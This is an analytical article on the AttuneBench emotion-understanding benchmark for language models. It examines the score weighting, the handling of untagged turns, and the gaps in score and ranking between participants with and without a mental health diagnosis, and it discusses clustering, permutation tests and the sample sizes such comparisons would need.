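Composite = 100 × (0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H).

E, V and H are each an average of the scores in their row of the table.

| Part | Scores that enter it | Weight of each score |
|---|---|---|
| E: emotion tracking | Emotion F1; Emotion VA | 12% |
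| V: evaluation of replies | Observed-behaviour accuracy; accuracy on the behaviour the participant wanted; accuracy on which of two replies the participant preferred | About 16.3% |
| H: the conversation as a whole | Bias-adjusted PANAS; predicted ratings of the chatbot's emotional skills; predicted answers about goals, emotional clarity and fit | 9% |

Emotion VA makes up 12% of the Composite, so a drop of 0.10 lowers the Composite by only 1.2 points. That is a large drop, given that all 11 models are within about 0.05 of each other on this measure. The formula doesn't include intensity error. GPT-5.5 scored 53.7, of which emotion tracking contributed only 4.8 points (24 × the average of 0.141 and 0.261).

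Guessing accounts for much of the rest. According to the notes to AttuneBench's *Leaderboard*, chance is about 50% for each of the three accuracies in V. A model that guessed at random on all three would score 24.5 points, slightly more than the 24 it could get for predicting every tag perfectly.

Lubrano and colleagues chose the weights partly because the choice of model explains only about 0.3% of the variation in Emotion F1. That is a sensible reason for ranking models but a poor one for comparing users, because scores may still differ a lot between groups of users even when all models do about equally badly. A group can even score lower on emotion tracking but higher on the Composite, as participants with anxiety or depression did.

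### Turns without a tag

How to score turns that the participant left untagged could be the scoring choice that matters most for comparing groups. If the model predicts any word on such a turn, nothing can match, and its F1 is 0. If the model also predicts nothing, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so whoever writes the scoring program has to pick a value. The widely used Python function *f1_score*, from scikit-learn, returns 0 unless the programmer changes the default, so a model that correctly predicts no tag gets the same score as one that is completely wrong.

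Untagged turns are common in AttuneBench. According to *Analysis*, participants attached 891 tags to the first five turns of their conversations. The 200 conversations have 1,000 such turns, so at least 109 turns had no tag. The true number is probably much higher, because a turn could have several tags. If tagged turns had 1.5 tags on average, 406 turns would have no tag.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that a model scores 0.30 on every tagged turn for two groups of users. One group tags nine turns out of ten and the other tags five, and the model correctly predicts no tag on all the others. (The numbers are again invented.)

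| Treatment of untagged turns | Average for users who tag 9 in 10 | Average for users who tag 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score them as 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Score them as 1 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The model makes the same predictions in every row, but depending on the row, it appears to track both groups equally well, or to do much worse or much better for the users who tag less. A condition that makes people forget an optional tag, as ADHD might, could produce a gap like this even if the model infers everyone's moods equally well.

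Lubrano and colleagues do not state in their paper how they scored untagged turns. Their released scoring scripts should show this, and anyone comparing groups would need to check them first. The low averages for Emotion VA suggest that many turns scored 0. The similarity formula gives 0 only to the two words furthest apart, so even a poor guess on a tagged turn should usually score above 0, yet no model averaged above 0.278. Counting untagged turns as 0 would explain the low averages, as would a stricter way of combining the words, or models often predicting no tag where the participant had one.

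An earlier plan for the same US government programme (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2022) sets a precedent for leaving such turns out, as it doesn't score segments without annotations. That is clearly right for segments that nobody has labelled. But AttuneBench participants reviewed every turn, and may have left some blank because the same feeling continued. If the woman tags "nervous" in turn 2 and nothing in turn 3, a model that predicts "nervous" for both may be right about how she feels in turn 3 even though its prediction doesn't match her tags.

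Leaving out untagged turns also distorts the scores, because a model that predicts distress on every turn would not be penalized for its false alarms on those turns. It is probably best to report two scores for each group: how often the model correctly predicts whether a turn has a tag, and its Emotion F1 on tagged turns alone. AttuneBench's software saves each model's predictions to files before scoring them, so researchers who have those files can calculate both scores without running the models again.

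## Scores for users with and without a diagnosis

AttuneBench's participants reported any mental health diagnoses when they applied, and Lubrano and colleagues used these answers to compare how well the 11 models did with different users. Six participants reported no diagnosis and held 107 of the 200 conversations. The other five held 93. Of those 93 conversations, 73 came from people with anxiety, depression or both, and 43 from people with autism, ADHD or both. The two groups overlap, with at least 23 conversations coming from people in both.

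The models tracked feelings much less well in the 93 conversations with diagnosed participants, yet their overall scores for those conversations were slightly higher.

| Group | Conversations | Emotion VA | Observed-behaviour accuracy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 107 | 0.310 | 0.837 | 51.94 |
| Any diagnosis | 93 | 0.202 | about 0.86 | 52.79 |
| Anxiety/depression | 73 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 53.98 |
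| Autism/ADHD | 43 | lower | slightly lower | 52.19 |

These are averages over all 11 models. The Emotion VA of 0.227 comes from the project's *Analysis* page. The 0.86 is calculated from the averages for all 200 conversations and for the no-diagnosis group. For autism/ADHD, Pareto describes a sharp fall and a slight one but gives no figures in the text.

### Tracking feelings and judging replies

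Emotion VA, the score that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.109 (35%) lower for participants with a diagnosis. This difference is about twice the gap between the best and worst models over all 200 conversations.

All 11 models scored lower for the diagnosed participants, so the gap is unlikely to come from a quirk in one company's training. But their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 11 separate studies would be, because the models all read the same transcripts and predicted the same tags. Anything unusual about those tags would affect every model.

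The averages also don't show which kind of mistake is more common for users with a diagnosis. In an invented example, a model scores 0 on half of the turns and 0.62 on the other half for users without a diagnosis, which averages 0.31. For users with a diagnosis, its average could fall to about 0.2 because its guesses are generally further off, so that it still scores 0 on half of the turns but only 0.4 on the rest. The average could also fall to about 0.2 because the model misses feelings more often, scoring 0 on two thirds of the turns and still 0.62 on the rest. If AttuneBench counts untagged turns as 0, this second pattern could appear because some participants tag less often.

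The project's front page, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, gives an example of the kind of message on which models supposedly do worst. A participant with diagnosed anxiety had read that couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce, and wrote that "it scared me because that's me and my boyfriend". According to the page, the participant felt two emotions at once. One should be easy to predict, because "scared" is on the PANAS list and a form of it is in the message. If the tags were "scared" and one other word, a model that predicted only "scared" would get an Emotion F1 of 0.67 for the turn, far above the usual average.

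A later message from the same participant, about not having known oneself at 19, looks harder. The page labels it as anxiety mixed with self-doubt, but the message contains no feeling word, and the PANAS has no word for doubt. The page omits the participant's tags and the models' predictions for both messages, so readers can't tell from it what the models got wrong.

The pattern reversed on yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, such as whether it included a follow-up question, made a moral judgement, or gave advice before asking anything. The models' answers matched participants' answers 83.7% of the time in the no-diagnosis group and 87.8% in the anxiety/depression group. The difference was again in the same direction for all 11 models.

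The result doesn't show that the models understand anxious or depressed users better in some other respect. Although Pareto describes it as models seeing what these users "are doing", the questions are about the chatbot's behaviour, and a model can answer many of them from the reply alone. Lubrano and colleagues think the chatbot's behaviour was probably less ambiguous in these conversations, rather than the models more capable.

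The models also predicted what participants had wanted the chatbot to do. Lubrano and colleagues write that the accuracy of these predictions showed a "reversed" pattern for autism/ADHD, which they take as a sign that the two diagnosis groups differ in kind. They don't give the accuracy scores in the paper's text.

### Why the Composite rose while Emotion VA fell

The Composite, AttuneBench's overall score out of 100, was 0.84 points higher for participants with any diagnosis than for those with none, and 2.04 points higher for those with anxiety or depression. Both differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat the conversations as independent, even though five people took part in 93 of them. For autism/ADHD the difference was 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

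A reader who saw only the Composite would conclude that the models do slightly better with diagnosed users. The scores conflict because Emotion VA makes up only 12% of the Composite. A fall of 0.109 therefore costs

100 × 0.12 × 0.109 = 1.31 points.

The diagnosed group finished 0.84 points ahead, so it must have gained 0.84 + 1.31 = 2.15 points on the other seven components, including Emotion F1. Some of that gain comes from observed-behaviour accuracy, which has a weight of about 16.3%. The table breaks down the difference for two groups.

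| Change from the no-diagnosis group, in Composite points | Any diagnosis | Anxiety/depression |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion VA | −1.31 | −1.00 |
| Observed-behaviour accuracy | +0.35 | +0.67 |
| Other six components together | +1.80 | +2.37 |
| Composite | +0.84 | +2.04 |

The third row is the total minus the first two rows. Several of its six components are probably higher for the anxiety/depression group. If only the accuracy on preferred replies differed, it would have to be 14.5 percentage points higher for that group to account for the 2.37 points.

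Emotion F1 probably didn't contribute to the gain. Across all the models' conversations, Emotion F1 and Emotion VA had a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean they always rank conversations in the same order), so a group with a much lower Emotion VA is likely to have a lower Emotion F1 too. If Emotion F1 were also 35% lower, the any-diagnosis group would lose about 0.7 points, and the remaining five components would have to make up 2.5 points rather than 1.8.

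So whether diagnosed users score higher on the Composite depends on how much weight its designers gave to emotion tracking. If Emotion VA had counted for 18% instead of 12%, with all the other weights reduced in proportion, the advantage for participants with any diagnosis would have disappeared. The advantage for participants with anxiety/depression would have disappeared at a weight of about 29%. Neither weight would be unreasonable for a benchmark of emotional intelligence.

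Emotion VA is therefore the better measure of whether chatbots track mood equally well, despite its own problems. The Composite measures how well a model predicts everything these participants reported about a conversation, most of which isn't mood.

### Autism and ADHD without anxiety or depression

The near-zero difference for autism/ADHD is misleading because that group combines conversations with very different scores. *Analysis* reports much lower scores than the paper for a group labelled autism/ADHD, with a Composite of 48.4 rather than 52.19 and an Emotion VA of only 0.107.

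The likely explanation is that the website puts each conversation into a single group, and counts people who have both kinds of diagnosis under anxiety/depression. That leaves 93 − 73 = 20 conversations from people who reported autism or ADHD but neither anxiety nor depression. The paper's averages imply a Composite for these 20 conversations of

(93 × 52.79 − 73 × 53.98) / 20 = 48.4,

which is the website's figure. The same calculation for Emotion VA gives 0.11, which fits 0.107 once rounding is taken into account. It would not work if some participants had reported only another condition, such as OCD or PTSD, but *Analysis* shows no conversations under "Other".

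The website lists 131 conversations for users with no diagnosis, 89 for anxiety/depression and 24 for autism/ADHD. These total 244, but the dataset has only 200 conversations. Overlap can't explain the difference, because nobody can belong to both of the first two groups, which alone total 220. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?* also mentions 12 participants where the paper has 11. The website's counts may come from a different version of the data. The paper's counts are safer to use because they add up.

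With the paper's counts, it is possible to separate the overlapping groups completely.

| Self-reported diagnoses | Conversations | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 51.9 |
| Anxiety/depression only | 50 | 53.3 |
| Autism/ADHD together with anxiety/depression | 23 | 55.4 |
| Autism/ADHD only | 20 | 48.4 |

So the published difference of 0.25 points is the average of one group that scored 3.5 points above the no-diagnosis group and another that scored 3.5 points below it. For the 20 conversations with autism or ADHD only, Emotion VA and the Composite no longer conflict, as both were lower than for participants without a diagnosis. The models' Emotion VA was about a third of its no-diagnosis value, which alone lowers the Composite by 2.4 points. Observed-behaviour accuracy was also lower, at roughly 0.79 by the same method. All 11 models had a lower Composite for these conversations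 than for the no-diagnosis group, with gaps from 0.8 points for GPT-5.4 to 7.3 for Mistral Large.

Lubrano and colleagues describe the effect for autism/ADHD as near zero. That is true of their mixed group of 43 conversations, but it is no reassurance for users who have autism or ADHD without anxiety or depression. The low scores come from 20 conversations, which may reflect the habits of one or two people, so they don't show that autism or ADHD was the cause.

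### How the ranking of models changes

The models that score best also differ between user groups. The table is sorted by the Composite for participants without a diagnosis, and ranks are in brackets.

| Model | No diagnosis | Anxiety/depression | Change, any diagnosis | Change, anxiety/depression | Change, autism/ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53.79 (1) | 56.35 (1) | +1.09 | +2.56 | −0.10 |
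| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.26 (2) | 51.30 (11) | −2.21 | −1.96 | −1.20 |
| MiMo-v2-Pro | 53.02 (3) | 55.23 (4) | +1.27 | +2.21 | +0.23 |
| Opus 4.7 | 53.01 (4) | 56.00 (3) | +1.36 | +2.99 | +0.08 |
| Mistral Large | 52.90 (5) | 51.83 (9) | −2.41 | −1.07 | −3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.87 (6) | 53.75 (7) | +0.06 | +0.88 | −0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.50 (7) | 56.23 (2) | +2.60 | +3.73 | +2.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 52.44 (8) | 54.75 (5) | +0.85 | +2.31 | +0.17 |
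| Grok 4 | 49.89 (9) | 51.41 (10) | +0.54 | +1.52 | +0.52 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.53 (10) | 52.90 (8) | +1.65 | +3.37 | +0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.15 (11) | 54.08 (6) | +4.48 | +5.93 | +3.91 |
| All models | 51.94 | 53.98 | +0.84 | +2.04 | +0.25 |

Qwen 2.5 72B ranks second of the 11 models for participants without a diagnosis and last for those with anxiety or depression. GPT-5.4 ranks last for participants without a diagnosis, but scores 5.93 points higher for those with anxiety or depression and ranks sixth. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.25. AttuneBench's public leaderboard, which doesn't separate the groups, places Qwen seventh and GPT-5.4 tenth, so neither position is a good guide to how the model did with either group.

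Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the first eight models in the no-diagnosis column are within 1.35 points of each other. Qwen could easily have come seventh instead of second. Its 1.96-point fall is not statistically significant after correction for testing 11 models, and neither is Mistral Large's. The gains for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are significant for users with anxiety or depression, but no model's change is significant for users with autism or ADHD.

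The gaps between the models' scores are more informative than their ranks. Qwen is 0.76 points ahead of GPT-5.5 for participants without a diagnosis, which is close to a tie. For participants with anxiety or depression, it is 4.93 points behind, a bigger gap than the 4.2 points between first and last place on the overall leaderboard. A company that tested the two models only on people without a diagnosis might reasonably choose Qwen, which cost about $0.04 per conversation against $0.83 for GPT-5.5, and would not discover the difference until people with anxiety or depression used its product.

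A model update can also benefit one group more than another. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the Composite rose by 4.35 points for participants without a diagnosis but by only 2.15 for those with anxiety or depression, so the overall gain of 3.5 points overstates the improvement for the second group. GPT-5.5 still scores higher for that group than for participants without a diagnosis.

These ranks are all for the Composite, so they don't show which model best tracks the moods of anxious or depressed users. Comparing the models on that would require each one's Emotion VA for each group, which the paper doesn't give. It reports only that every model scored lower for participants with a diagnosis.

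### Comparisons that are still missing

The paper doesn't report Emotion F1, which measures exact matches, by diagnosis group. Those scores would be a useful check on Emotion VA, which credits near misses. If F1 fell as much as VA did, the lexicon's coordinates would be a less likely explanation for the gap.

It doesn't give intensity error by group either, or the direction of the errors. So no published result shows whether models rate the strength of feelings equally well for people with and without a diagnosis. The overall intensity errors could occur if models were equally accurate for both groups, or if they consistently underestimated how nervous anxious participants felt.

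*Analysis* comes closest to comparing these groups with a chart of how far each model's estimates were from participants' final ratings of all 20 PANAS words. For "nervous", the average error ranged from 0.6 points for Opus 4.6 to 1.3 for Grok 4, on the 7-point scale. The page presents the chart as a way to see whether models over- or underestimate particular feelings, but the chart gives absolute errors, which don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. It also combines all participants, so it can't show whether the errors differ by diagnosis.

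Lubrano and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that might have helped explain the gap, but they did not design them for that purpose. In a pilot, three people predicted participants' tags for seven conversations. Only one conversation came from someone with anxiety or depression, and only one from someone with autism or ADHD, so the pilot can't show whether human readers have the same difficulty as the models. In the other experiment, the researchers gave the models participants' psychological profiles for 25 conversations but did not report the results by diagnosis. It is still unclear whether a model tracks an anxious user's mood better when it is given information about the anxiety.

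Some of the missing figures may already be public. Lubrano and colleagues say that a file in their code repository, *diagnosis_subset_output.txt*, contains each model's results by group "for all metrics". They give Emotion VA and the three accuracies as examples but don't mention intensity error, so it is unclear whether the file includes it.

Other researchers could calculate scores for each group using the public scoring scripts and the released dataset, which includes anonymized participant profiles. For each group, they would need the intensity error and the average of predicted minus reported intensity, which shows whether a model tends to guess too high or too low. At the prices Lubrano and colleagues paid, rerunning all 200 conversations would cost about $8 for Qwen 2.5 72B and $324 for Opus 4.7.

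AttuneBench would be worth running again, because AI companies have since released stronger models. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a benchmark of professional work tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). In May 2026, the AttuneBench leaderboard still listed only the original 11 models and gave no scores by diagnosis. No results for newer models appear to have been published since.

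AttuneBench's results give little reason to assume that newer models have narrowed the gap, since the newer or generally more capable models among its 11 did little better on Emotion VA. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 (0.261 against 0.265), and Opus 4.7 scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (0.255 against 0.250). Both Opus models scored below Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 (0.276) and Qwen 2.5 72B (0.257), which dates from 2024.

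## Telling a diagnosis apart from the few people who report it

Newer models might score better on AttuneBench, but they would still be predicting the moods of the same 11 people. Five of the 11 reported a diagnosis, and one person held more than half of the conversations from those five. The gap in Emotion VA could therefore come from the diagnoses or from the way a few individuals write and tag.

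### Asking, screening or interviewing

To compare people with and without a condition, researchers first have to decide who has it. They can ask participants which diagnoses they have, give them a symptom questionnaire with a cut-off score, or have a clinician interview them.

Lubrano and colleagues asked applicants about conditions such as ADHD, anxiety, depression, autism, OCD and PTSD on the application form, where they could also answer "none" or decline to say. The 11 people accepted then completed short screening questionnaires, with ten questions on autistic traits, six on ADHD, and four each on depression and anxiety. Pareto says these questionnaires allow subgroup analyses, but the published groups are based only on the reported diagnoses, which nobody verified.

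Asking people about their diagnoses is easy, but it only finds those who have seen a clinician, received a diagnosis and are willing to mention it. Davis, Cullen and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators of mental disorders in UK Biobank*, compared reported diagnoses with symptoms in 157,363 British volunteers, whose average age was 65. The volunteers said which diagnoses a professional had given them and answered questions based on standard diagnostic interviews. Of those who reported a diagnosis, 60% had met the symptom criteria for at least one of four outcomes at some point in their lives, compared with 15% of those who reported none.

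The two methods agreed better on depression (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on anxiety (0.28). Only 26% of the people who reported an anxiety diagnosis had met the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder, while 53% had met those for depression. The comparison somewhat understates agreement on anxiety, because the symptom questions covered only one anxiety disorder and the self-report option also included "nerves".

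Screening questionnaires can find people whose condition hasn't been diagnosed, but they also flag people who don't have it. According to *ADHD in Adulthood*, self-reported symptom measures are more sensitive than clinicians' interviews but less specific. These measures can also disagree with a correct diagnosis, since someone whose depression lifted years ago may still report the diagnosis but have no symptoms now.

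The most thorough option is for a clinician to interview every participant. If the clinician only confirms the diagnoses that participants report, people with undiagnosed conditions stay in the comparison group. For AttuneBench, this would have meant 11 interviews, which is little work compared with annotating 200 conversations.

### Undiagnosed people and merged conditions

If AttuneBench's six participants without a diagnosis were like the British volunteers, there would be a 62% chance (1 − 0.85⁶) that at least one of them had met the symptom criteria. This estimate is rough because the volunteers were older and not representative even of Britain.

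Other research also finds that many people are undiagnosed. Maske, Hapke and colleagues (2017), in *Respondents' report of a clinician-diagnosed depression in health surveys*, used diagnostic interviews with more than 4,000 German adults. Only 33% of those with major depression in the past year reported that a clinician had diagnosed it, and the share was 23% among 18- to 29-year-olds. Autism probably goes undiagnosed even more often. *Are items from current self-report measures adequate for assessing autistic traits* cites estimates that about 53% of young autistic adults in the UK are undiagnosed, as are 89% of those in middle age and 97% of older autistic adults.

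If a condition makes moods harder to track, undiagnosed people in the comparison group will lower that group's score and make the gap look smaller than it is. But undiagnosed people may also differ from diagnosed people in other ways, so the gap may partly reflect who gets diagnosed. For example, *Personality disorder diagnoses in UK Autistic people* suggests that undiagnosed autistic people may have fewer communication difficulties. *Risks Associated With Undiagnosed ADHD and/or Autism* reports that clinicians often miss ADHD and autism in girls, people from ethnic minorities and people with less money.

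The groups also overlap in ways the labels don't show. In the German survey, 55% of people who reported diagnosed depression also had an anxiety disorder. *Autism in Adults in Romania* describes autistic adults who are diagnosed with anxiety or depression while their autism goes unnoticed. So a participant AttuneBench counts under anxiety/depression could be autistic without knowing it.

Merging autism with ADHD makes the group larger but its results less informative. Forgotten tags and messages without emotion words could both lower the score, but they need different remedies. Lubrano and colleagues don't say how many people in the merged group reported each condition, so the group's average can't be attributed to either one.

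### Working out who is in each group

The paper gives the number of conversations each participant held: 50, 41, 37, 20, 12, 11, 10, 10, 4, 3 and 2. It doesn't identify which of these people reported a diagnosis, but the group totals narrow it down a lot. The five people with any diagnosis held 93 conversations, those with anxiety or depression held 73, and those with autism or ADHD held 43.

Only five combinations of five people add up to 93, if the two people with 10 conversations count as interchangeable. Two of the combinations leave out the person with 50 conversations, and neither works:

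- 41 + 37 + 10 + 3 + 2 contains no subset that adds up to 73.
- 41 + 20 + 12 + 10 + 10 contains no subset that adds up to 43.

The other three combinations all include the person with 50. That person can't be in the autism/ADHD group, which has only 43 conversations. The other four people held exactly 43 between them, so all four must be in it. The anxiety/depression group needs the person with 50, because the other four can't reach 73 without them. It also needs 23 more conversations from people who are in both groups, which leaves these possibilities:

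| The five people's conversations | Anxiety/depression only | Both | Autism/ADHD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 11, 10, 2 | 50 | 11 + 10 + 2 | 20 |
| 50, 20, 10, 10, 3 | 50 | 10 + 10 + 3 | 20 |
| 50, 20, 10, 10, 3 | 50 | 20 + 3 | 10 + 10 |
| 50, 12, 11, 10, 10 | 50 | 12 + 11 | 10 + 10 |

In every row, one person supplied 50 of the 73 anxiety/depression conversations (68%), and the other four people with a diagnosis make up the whole autism/ADHD group. The participants with 41 and 37 conversations must both be in the comparison group, where together they held 78 of the 107 conversations. The placement of the participant with 41 is confirmed, because that person is the pilot annotator who reported no diagnosis.

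It is now possible to match the separate groups' Composite scores to numbers of people. For the person with 50 conversations, the score comes from the total for all participants with a diagnosis minus the total for autism/ADHD:

(93 × 52.79 − 43 × 52.19) / 50 = 53.3.

For people in both groups, it is

(73 × 53.98 + 43 × 52.19 − 93 × 52.79) / 23 = 55.4.

Apart from the published average for people without a diagnosis, the scores below are derived figures.

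| Self-reported diagnoses | People | Conversations | Composite | Difference from none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 107 | 51.9 | |
| Anxiety/depression only | 1 | 50 | 53.3 | +1.4 |
| Both | 2 or 3 | 23 | 55.4 | +3.5 |
| Autism/ADHD only | 1 or 2 | 20 | about 48.4 | −3.5 |

Readers can check the second row against the paper. The same subtraction for each model puts Opus 4.6 first for the person with 50 conversations, at 55.9, and Opus 4.6 is also the best model for that participant according to the paper.

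The published autism/ADHD average combines a rise in two or three people with a fall in one or two others, and the two cancel out. We can't tell from these numbers whether autism and ADHD have opposite effects with and without anxiety or depression, or whether these four people just differ from one another.

More than one person contributes to the gap in Emotion VA. Emotion VA was 0.227 for the anxiety/depression group and about 0.11 for the people with autism or ADHD only, compared with 0.310 for people without a diagnosis. Nobody is in both lower-scoring groups, so at least two of the five people with a diagnosis must have scored below the no-diagnosis average.

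### How much information the conversations carry

The paper's tests treat conversations as independent. But one person's conversations tend to be alike, because that person chooses the words, decides when to tag and interprets the 7-point scale in all of them. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) therefore recommends treating everything from one user as a cluster, and only different users as independent.

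People can differ a lot even within one diagnosis group. For two participants with no reported diagnosis, Opus 4.7 predicted which of two replies they preferred. It was right 57% of the time for the one with 41 conversations and 78% for the one with 37. That difference of 20 percentage points is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 11 models on this task.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between people. If ρ is 0, a person's conversations are no more alike than anyone else's. If it is 1, they all get the same score, and a second conversation from the same person adds nothing. The design effect converts ρ into a loss of information:

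design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per person. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information.

AttuneBench's participants held very different numbers of conversations, so the plain average of 18.2 would make the loss look too small. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for unequal clusters. For averages that count every conversation equally, it amounts to using a size-weighted m:

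m = (50² + 41² + 37² + … + 2²) / 200 = 6,444 / 200 = 32.2.

If 10% of the variation lies between people, the design effect is 1 + 31.2 × 0.1 = 4.1.

| Variation between people | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | Error bars should be wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 10.4 | 19 | 3.2 |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reporting ρ and the number of clusters, but Lubrano and colleagues don't report ρ. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, though the full range is very wide. Those values come from studies of groups such as school classes, and one person's repeated ratings are probably more alike than the results of 20 classmates. For AttuneBench, a value of 0.10 seems moderate, and 0.30 is high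 but quite possible.

Errors of this size also occur in ordinary AI benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. It was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after adjusting for questions that shared a passage.

The adjustment works less well with very few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true score. When the problems came from only 10 templates, ordinary intervals contained it 51% of the time. Intervals made by resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time, which is better but still too low. On a coding benchmark with tasks from just two sources, intervals made the same way contained the true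 score only 53% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that ordinary error bars are too narrow in small evaluations, including clustered ones.

AttuneBench calculates its error bars for the diagnosis groups by resampling conversations. Resampling people would be better, but with five people in one group and six in the other, the error bars would probably still be too narrow. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the variation between clusters from other data. For AttuneBench, that would mean a separate study in which many people each hold a few conversations.

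Averaging over 11 models doesn't help either. The models produce 2,200 scores from 200 conversations, but all the scores concern the same 11 people's tags. At least one of the paper's pooled tests counts each score as a separate observation. It compares conversations by how the participant's mood changed, and its test statistic (Kruskal–Wallis H) is 234.6. H is always smaller than the number of observations, so the test must have used more than 200. Miller warns against a similar mistake, in which researchers count several answers to one question as independent. Adding a twelfth model would make the p-values from such tests smaller without adding information about people with a diagnosis.

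### The smallest p-value that 11 people allow

A permutation test avoids most of these problems by counting each person once. The researcher averages Emotion VA for each participant and finds the difference between the five with a diagnosis and the six without. She then labels five people as "diagnosed" in every possible way and counts how many of these splits give a difference at least as large as the real one.

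Eleven people can be split into groups of six and five in 462 ways. In the most extreme split, all five people with a diagnosis score below all six without one. The p-value for that result is 1/462, or about 0.004 when doubled to allow for a difference in either direction. With fewer people, the smallest possible p-value is higher.

| Group compared with the six people without a diagnosis | People | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
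|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis | 5 | 462 | 0.004 |
| Autism/ADHD | 4 | 210 | 0.010 |
| Anxiety/depression | 3 or 4 | 84 or 210 | 0.024 or 0.010 |
| Autism/ADHD only | 1 or 2 | 7 or 28 | 0.29 or 0.07 |
| Anxiety/depression only | 1 | 7 | 0.29 |

Lubrano and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the higher Composite in the anxiety/depression group, but no permutation test on these people could give a p-value that low. In such a test, the large fall in scores among people with only autism or ADHD couldn't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, whatever its size.

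A t-test on the 11 averages could give smaller p-values. Rutterford and colleagues note that it works fairly well with few clusters, but it depends on assumptions about how scores are distributed, which are hard to check with 11 values. They generally advise against trials with few clusters, partly because the groups are more likely to differ in other ways. With five people in one group and six in the other, a difference in age, typing habits or openness could easily coincide with diagnosis by chance.

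The paper doesn't give each participant's average Emotion VA, so readers can't run the permutation test from its tables. Anyone with the released data and the models' saved predictions could run it in minutes, and it would be the most useful addition to the published analysis. A p-value near 0.004 would mean that the 35% gap holds for everyone in the study, while a p-value of 0.2 would mean that it comes mostly from two or three prolific participants.

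### Repeating the comparison within each person

Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge that tests on conversations may overstate the effective sample size, because each participant contributed between 2 and 50 conversations. They recommend a larger pool of participants with a cap on each person's submissions. Their payment scheme may have added to the imbalance, since participants earned $20 an hour plus a $50 bonus for every 10 accepted submissions.

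They also repeated their main model comparisons on each participant's conversations separately. One or the other of the two Opus models was best at predicting preferred replies for seven of the 11 participants. If all 11 models were equally good, this would happen for seven or more people only about once in a thousand times. Opus 4.7 was worse than Mistral Large at predicting how participants wanted the chatbot to behave. The paper says this held for nine of the 11 people, but its table shows it for all 11.

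This is good evidence for the rankings. All the models predicted the same people's answers, so a person's habit of writing in fragments or rarely tagging affects every model and largely cancels out when they are compared. Each of the 11 people is therefore a separate test of the ranking.

Repeating the analysis within each participant's conversations can't show whether diagnosis explains the gap between diagnosis groups, because nobody in the study appears both with and without a diagnosis. A participant's depression stays constant across her conversations, as do her vocabulary, her patience with the tagging screen and the topics she drew, so the analysis can't separate the effect of depression from the others.

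For conditions that come and go, researchers could separate the effect of the condition from the traits of the few people who report it by following the same people over time. If a model tracks someone's mood less well during a depressive episode than after recovery, their general writing style is unlikely to be the reason. This wouldn't work for autism, which is lifelong.

### How many people a comparison needs

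A study should have enough people to detect a difference that matters. Suppose that researchers want to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes how much people's average scores vary within a group. They want an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists (80% power), with the usual 5% threshold for significance. With one average per person, the formula in Rutterford and colleagues gives

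2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² = 62.7,

or 63 people per group. Adding one per group, a common correction for small samples, makes it 64, so the study needs 128 people in all. With six people in one group and five in the other, a study has the same chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 1.9 standard deviations.

Detecting a larger gap takes fewer people. If people's averages on Emotion VA had a standard deviation of 0.10 (an invented figure), AttuneBench's gap of 0.109 would be about 1.1 standard deviations, and 15 people per group would be enough to detect it.

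Having each person hold several conversations makes their average more precise, but extra conversations soon add little. Suppose the target gap is half the standard deviation of single-conversation scores, and differences between people account for 30% of the variation in those scores.

| Conversations per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 20 | 23 |
| No limit | 20 |

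Having each person hold five conversations instead of one cuts the number of people needed by more than half, while going from five to 20 cuts it by only six more per group and quadruples each person's work. AttuneBench could have collected far more information from the same number of conversations. If 100 people had held two each, the design effect at 30% would have been 1.3, and the 200 conversations would have provided as much information as 154 independent ones rather than 19.

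Comparing each of anxiety, depression, ADHD and autism with no diagnosis would take five groups, or 320 people at 64 per group. These groups would be hard to fill because many people with one of these conditions also have another. Excluding people with more than one would leave an unusual sample, so it is more realistic to record every diagnosis and estimate the conditions' effects together. That works only if the study has enough people with each common combination, and AttuneBench has at most three people with any of these combinations.

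## Whether a richer emotional signal explains the scores

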